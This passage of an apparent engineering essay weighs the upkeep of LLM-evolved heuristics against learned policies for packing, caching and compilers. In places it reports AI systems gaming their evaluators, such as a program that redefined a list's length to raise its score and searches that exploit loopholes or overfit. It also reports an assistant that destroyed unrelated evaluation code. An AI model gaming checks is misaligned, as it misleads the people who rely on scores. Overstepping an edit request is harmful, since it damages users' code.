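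A quick fix to readable code can also do harm, especially if a tool chooses it. Sim and colleagues used an automatic tuner to adjust c12's thresholds on only five problems from c12's distribution. On one dataset from that distribution, c12's excess rose from 4.19% to 6.06%, the same as best fit's, so the tuning removed the entire benefit of the search. Engineers should test even a one-line change on more than five problems.

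Fallback again depends on the surrounding system. WAKMan's server adopts whichever eviction rule had the higher simulated hit rate. *Cold-RL* (2025) combines a learned eviction policy for the NGINX web server with an instant fallback. For packing, best fit is a sensible fallback, since it led on most datasets without any tuning in the benchmark by Sim and colleagues. Switching back to it would stop the waste on new jobs, whether the faulty scores came from a heuristic or a neural network.

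### Whether code is more predictable than a network

Repeatability is no reason to prefer code over a learned policy, because a network with fixed weights is deterministic, like c12. The network returns the same score every time for the same inputs, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Some learned policies, including LRB, keep training while they run, so their scores can change from one day to the next, but engineers can prevent this by freezing the weights.

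An engineer can work out how c12 will handle inputs it has never seen. Before the new service starts, someone who knows that its jobs are 15 units can calculate that eight will fit on a machine. For a network, the team would have to simulate jobs of that size. That may take only minutes, but someone has to think of the case first, whereas seeing c12's threshold of 21 prompts an engineer to ask what happens to smaller jobs.

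Learned policies can have provable limits too. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (2025) presents GUARD, a wrapper for learned eviction policies designed to limit the damage from bad predictions while still achieving the best possible result when predictions are perfect. GUARD divides time into phases and lets the policy choose what to evict as long as it seems to be doing well. It does not depend on how the policy makes its choices. If an item is requested after being evicted earlier in the same phase, GUARD treats the eviction as a mistake. It brings the item back, protects it until the phase ends, and makes room by evicting a random item that has not been requested since the phase began.

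c14 shows how little of this readable code may offer. Its dependence on the order of the bins means that knowing a job's size and the free space on one machine is not enough to predict anything. When jobs of 20 units arrive and each takes a machine of its own, the team can calculate every score and still have no obvious line to edit. Deleting the line that compares neighbouring bins would not stop the waste. Sim and colleagues also tuned c14's constants, and its average excess on the benchmark improved by less than 1%. They tuned on Weibull problems, so tuning on the new jobs might do better, but nothing in the code indicates which constant to try first. The team's best option would be to switch to best fit and investigate by experiment, as it would with a network.

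## Maintaining evolved code and learned policies

A scheduling rule can stay in service for years. In that time the jobs change, engineers rewrite the software around the rule, and the people who released it move to other teams. Chen and colleagues claim that Magellan's heuristics have maintenance properties "identical, or very close, to those of human-authored compiler code". This is a fair description of the file that runs in production, but engineers need more than that file to change it well.

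### What a team has to look after

| Purpose | Learned policy | Evolved heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Making today's decisions | Weights, the library that runs them, the code that computes each input | The program, the code that computes each input |
| Changing the decisions | Training data, training pipeline and its settings | A text editor for small changes; the evaluator, prompt and starting program for a new search |
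| Knowing when to act | Performance measures, retraining dates | Performance measures |
| Judging a change | Someone who understands the model's training and tests | Someone who understands the program |

Both evolved code and learned policies need their inputs maintained. Suppose a policy uses the length of the job queue, and another team starts counting a batch of 50 jobs as one. Whether the policy is a network or a program, it would not report an error and could make worse decisions. But an engineer can search the program for the queue's name and see which line depends on it. Some changes also break code visibly. Magellan's inliner calls LLVM's interfaces, so if LLVM's maintainers remove one of them, the compiler will not build until someone repairs the heuristic.

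The training pipeline can need as much engineering as the model. *Making a Pipeline Production-Ready* (2025) describes SPIRA, which uses a neural network to detect respiratory insufficiency. Its first training code, published in 2020, was a set of research scripts with no planned structure. The team has been developing the production system in stages since 2021, and now uses usage logs to help decide whether to retrain the model, redesign it or redeploy a component. According to the literature review *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), drift can make both models and test cases obsolete, and the software that detects drift needs maintenance too. Still, some learned policies need little attention. Google's inlining network was about two years old when it roughly tied with Magellan's code.

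An engineer can edit an evolved heuristic without the search system or evaluator that produced it. Running a new search, however, requires an evaluator that matches the current production system. If a data centre adds a new kind of machine, someone has to add it to the simulator and record new workloads. A team that trains a policy in a simulator has to do the same work, so using evolved code instead removes the need for a training pipeline and software to run the network, but not for a simulator.

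The records of a search easily become disorganized. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. One found it "really difficult" to tell experiments apart, and another asked for a tree of modifications and an easier way to restore old versions. The assistant that helped them set up experiments sometimes destroyed other parts of the evaluation code when a user asked it to update one function. An engineering team should therefore store the exact evaluator, workloads, prompt and starting program with the released heuristic, so that someone can still find them two years later.

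The evaluator also contains checks added after earlier failures. One mathematician reported that a program had created a new type of list and redefined its length to get a better score. If a team loses the check that prevents this, its next search may exploit the same loophole.

### Editing, retuning or searching again

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats the response to drift in a production model as a choice among retraining it, alerting people and rolling back. The owners of an evolved heuristic can also alert people or roll back, but they have more ways to change it, since they can edit the code, retune its constants or run a new search.

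Editing works best when the maintainers know why the code is as it is. Suppose the jobs that c12 packs used to range from 20 to 100 units and now range from 30 to 100. c12 still leaves gaps of 22 to 29 units for later jobs, but no job now fits in them. An engineer who knows that the cut-off of 21 was just above the smallest job size can raise it to 31 and test the result the same day. The engineer can't work out from the job sizes alone whether c12's other threshold, 7, should now be 6 or 9, so that number needs a tuner.

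Retuning a program's constants keeps its structure, so what the maintainers know about it still applies. In the tuning experiment by Pelleriti and colleagues, a typical program had six adjustable constants. Tuning improved most of the 36 programs but made six worse. On one geometry problem, a tuned program from the middle of a search scored 0.886, while the whole search had reached only 0.521. These were unfinished programs on an unchanged problem, so the results are only indirect evidence about old programs on new workloads. Tuning that fails to improve on the old constants does little harm, provided the team tests on enough data to notice.

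How engineers store the constants affects how easy they are to retune. Chen and colleagues told the language model to expose each constant as a compiler flag, which engineers can set when they run the compiler, so they can try new values without rebuilding it. If the constants are scattered through the code, someone has to find them and decide which are safe to change.

A new search makes most sense when the program lacks an input it needs. Google's Borg function considers only CPU and memory, so tuning could not make it account for a third resource such as accelerator memory. An engineer could add a term by hand, but would then have to decide how heavily to weigh each of the three resources, which is the kind of question that led Google to use a search.

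### What another search costs

Language-model fees are now low for problems with fast evaluators. Cheng and colleagues report that most of their solutions took under 8 hours and less than $30 to find. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) reports better results for less money. The system sends about 90% of the edits to a small language model and uses a larger one only occasionally, to write a new kind of program. To keep the small model from repeating itself, the database groups programs by features such as loop count or running time and keeps only the best in each group.

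LEVI cost $4.50 per task on six tasks where other systems cost $15 to $30, and $12.50 against $20 on the seventh, ordering database transactions. It had the best score on six of the seven. The other systems' scores came from published runs with more expensive models, so the comparison mixes differences in models, budgets and search methods. Tanveer ran a fairer test for the blog of the Berkeley project on AI-driven systems research. LEVI and two other systems used the same small model for 750 successful evaluations, with three runs each on two tasks. LEVI scored 64.9 on transactions, against 59.9 and 54.4, and 44.9 on scheduling jobs on spot instances, against 43.2 and 37.5. These results support his claim that the search method matters, though the second lead is small.

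The dollar figures appear to cover only language-model calls. Magellan had to rebuild a compiler and measure a large program for each new set of rules, and its searches took between a day and a half and a week. Tanveer accepts that larger models make more sense when a single evaluation takes an hour, because each attempt then matters more. He also reports that small models exploit weaknesses in the evaluator more often, so some of the savings go toward checking.

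A search usually takes more than one attempt. The mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues studied averaged about 200 experiments each, on many different problems. They often launched a short run, found that the program was exploiting a loophole in the evaluator or that the score gave too little guidance, and restarted with a corrected evaluator. A team that has kept its evaluator can skip most of this work when it repeats an old search, but a new workload can open new loopholes.

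### How programs change from one search to the next

A new search may also lengthen the program. In the 59 searches on mathematical problems that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed, the best program typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many hard-coded constants. If a team starts with 50 lines and 10 constants, searches again every quarter from the latest version, and sees the same growth each time, it will have about 156 lines and 84 constants after a year. This projection is pessimistic, since program size hardly changed in 62 searches on programming-contest problems, which started from much larger programs.

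Growth can also come through dependencies. Edits that added an outside library were the most likely to raise the score, with odds about 3.6 times as high. That figure is based on only 104 edits, and this was the one category where the automatic labels failed to match a human's. But an evaluator that measures only performance does not penalize an extra library, which maintainers then have to update and monitor for security problems.

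Each new search is another chance to overfit. On the contest problems, two of the four search systems overfitted at least 30% of the time. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its visible score had risen. If a team runs a search every quarter and always tests on the same held-out workloads, it will gradually select programs that suit those workloads, so it needs fresh recordings for each search.

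Maintainers are more likely to recognise the evolved program, and so have less to relearn, if the search starts from the program in production. In the contest problems, the winning program was typically four edits away from the starting program, and in the mathematics problems it was six. But a single edit can rewrite the whole program, so a few edits can still produce a large diff. The team could also subtract points from a program's score for each changed line, so that a tiny gain would not justify replacing code that people have just learned.

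### Who owns code that nobody designed

The case for evolved code is strongest when the program is short. The program can sit in the same repository as the rest of the scheduler and have a named owner. If that owner leaves, the next one can read it in an afternoon.

But an owner often needs to know why the code looks as it does. When a handwritten rule contains an odd constant, a maintainer can ask its author or read the message that accompanied the change. The record of a search shows which edit raised the score, but not why. AlphaEvolve can summarise programs in plain language, and Bäuerle and colleagues describe the summaries as vague but useful for deciding which programs to study. To judge progress on programs of more than 1,000 lines, their users usually looked at score charts and pictures of the results rather than reading the code, but someone who later has to repair such a program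 needs to understand the code itself.

Sometimes the search uses a method that already has a name. Cheng and colleagues wanted to balance work in a language model built from many smaller networks, called experts, by making more copies of the busy ones. A search tool drew on the similar problem of allocating seats in Congress by population and used Hamilton's method, which dates from the 18th century. The code is machine-written, but a maintainer can look up how the method works and where it behaves strangely. The owner should record the name in the comments as soon as someone recognises the method.

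No published study seems to follow evolved heuristics through years of maintenance. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes the long-term effects of even AI-generated code in general as insufficiently understood. The closest evidence is about ordinary code that AI agents added to open-source projects.

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, compared 508 files written by agents with 508 written by people over at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes. Bug fixes made up 12% of the changes to them, compared with 17% for the human files. The agents' files may have needed less maintenance, but developers may also have left them alone because they were hard to understand or because nothing used them. People made 83% of the later changes to the agents' files.

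A larger analysis, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), found much the same division of labour. It followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects, and people made 87.7% of the changes to agents' code. About one change in four fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code. Whether agents' code lasted longer than human code depended partly on the method. For Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed its code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. Only three did after allowing for the fact that lines in the same project tend to change together. These studies give no good reason to expect more bugs in evolved heuristics, but they suggest that people will do most of the upkeep.

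Upkeep also includes the computing and memory that code uses. Researchers at Google studied a year of production code in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Computing use grew about 5% more for functions that were mostly AI-written than for human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more. Engineers reverted AI-written changes about 10% less often than human-written ones, but reviewers opened 1.92 times as many discussions on them that had to be resolved before merging. That ratio does not adjust for length, and the AI-written changes were longer, with a median of 89 lines against 33. Tran and colleagues conclude that the burden of AI-written code has shifted from sudden failures to ongoing maintenance and operation.

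A scoring function that runs for every candidate machine could have the same problem if the evaluator measures how well jobs fit but not how long the function takes. Tran and colleagues found that AI-written code used about twice as many explicit loops and relied less on optimised standard libraries. In a test on 50 functions, telling the model which inefficiencies to avoid reduced the warnings by 11%. For evolved code, the simpler remedy is to include running time in the score.

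A team can also measure maintainability directly. *Echoes of AI* (2025) judges it mainly by how easily a new developer can add features to existing code. The team could ask an engineer new to a heuristic to add a resource or handle a new type of job, then record how long this takes and how many existing decisions change by accident. If the engineer would rather rewrite the heuristic, it is hard to maintain even if the code is readable.

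### A heuristic for every workload

Cheap searches make it tempting to write a separate heuristic for each workload. Tanveer argues that companies should make the search part of their automated software pipeline. A company that schedules work across several cloud regions could rerun the search every night with its own traffic, hardware and service targets, instead of using the same algorithm as everyone else.

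The cost of the search then matters less than the cost of understanding the result. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to read, test and describe a 50-line heuristic, and that hour costs the company $100. Cutting the search cost from $30 to $4.50 lowers the total from $130 to $104.50, about a fifth. If the company ran a new search for each of 1,000 workloads every night, it would spend $4,500 a night on language models, and the reviews would take 1,000 hours, a full day's work for 125 engineers.

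No company would have people decide which evolved programs to release, so releases would have to depend on automatic tests. Companies such as Uber already release retrained models that way and could use the same process for evolved heuristics. Vulcan's automatic guarantees would not be enough, because they do not ensure that a heuristic's decisions are sensible.

Even if no one read the evolved code before deployment, an engineer could still read the program that failed, an advantage over learned weights. But the engineer would be seeing it for the first time during the incident, and the nightly search might already have replaced it. The company would therefore have to archive every version and log which one made each decision. The next search would also discard the engineer's repair unless someone added the failure to the evaluator.

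Sharing one program and giving each workload its own constants is less demanding. Reviewers would read the program once and check that the constants stay within a sensible range. The two-number packing rule from the audit by Herrmann and Pallez suits this well. A thousand workloads would need 2,000 numbers, each with the same meaning everywhere, and a tuner can find a pair in minutes. Some workloads will do better with their own program. Spot instances and caches, for example, probably need different logic. The company can allow an exception where the gain on fresh data covers the cost of an engineer to learn and maintain the program.
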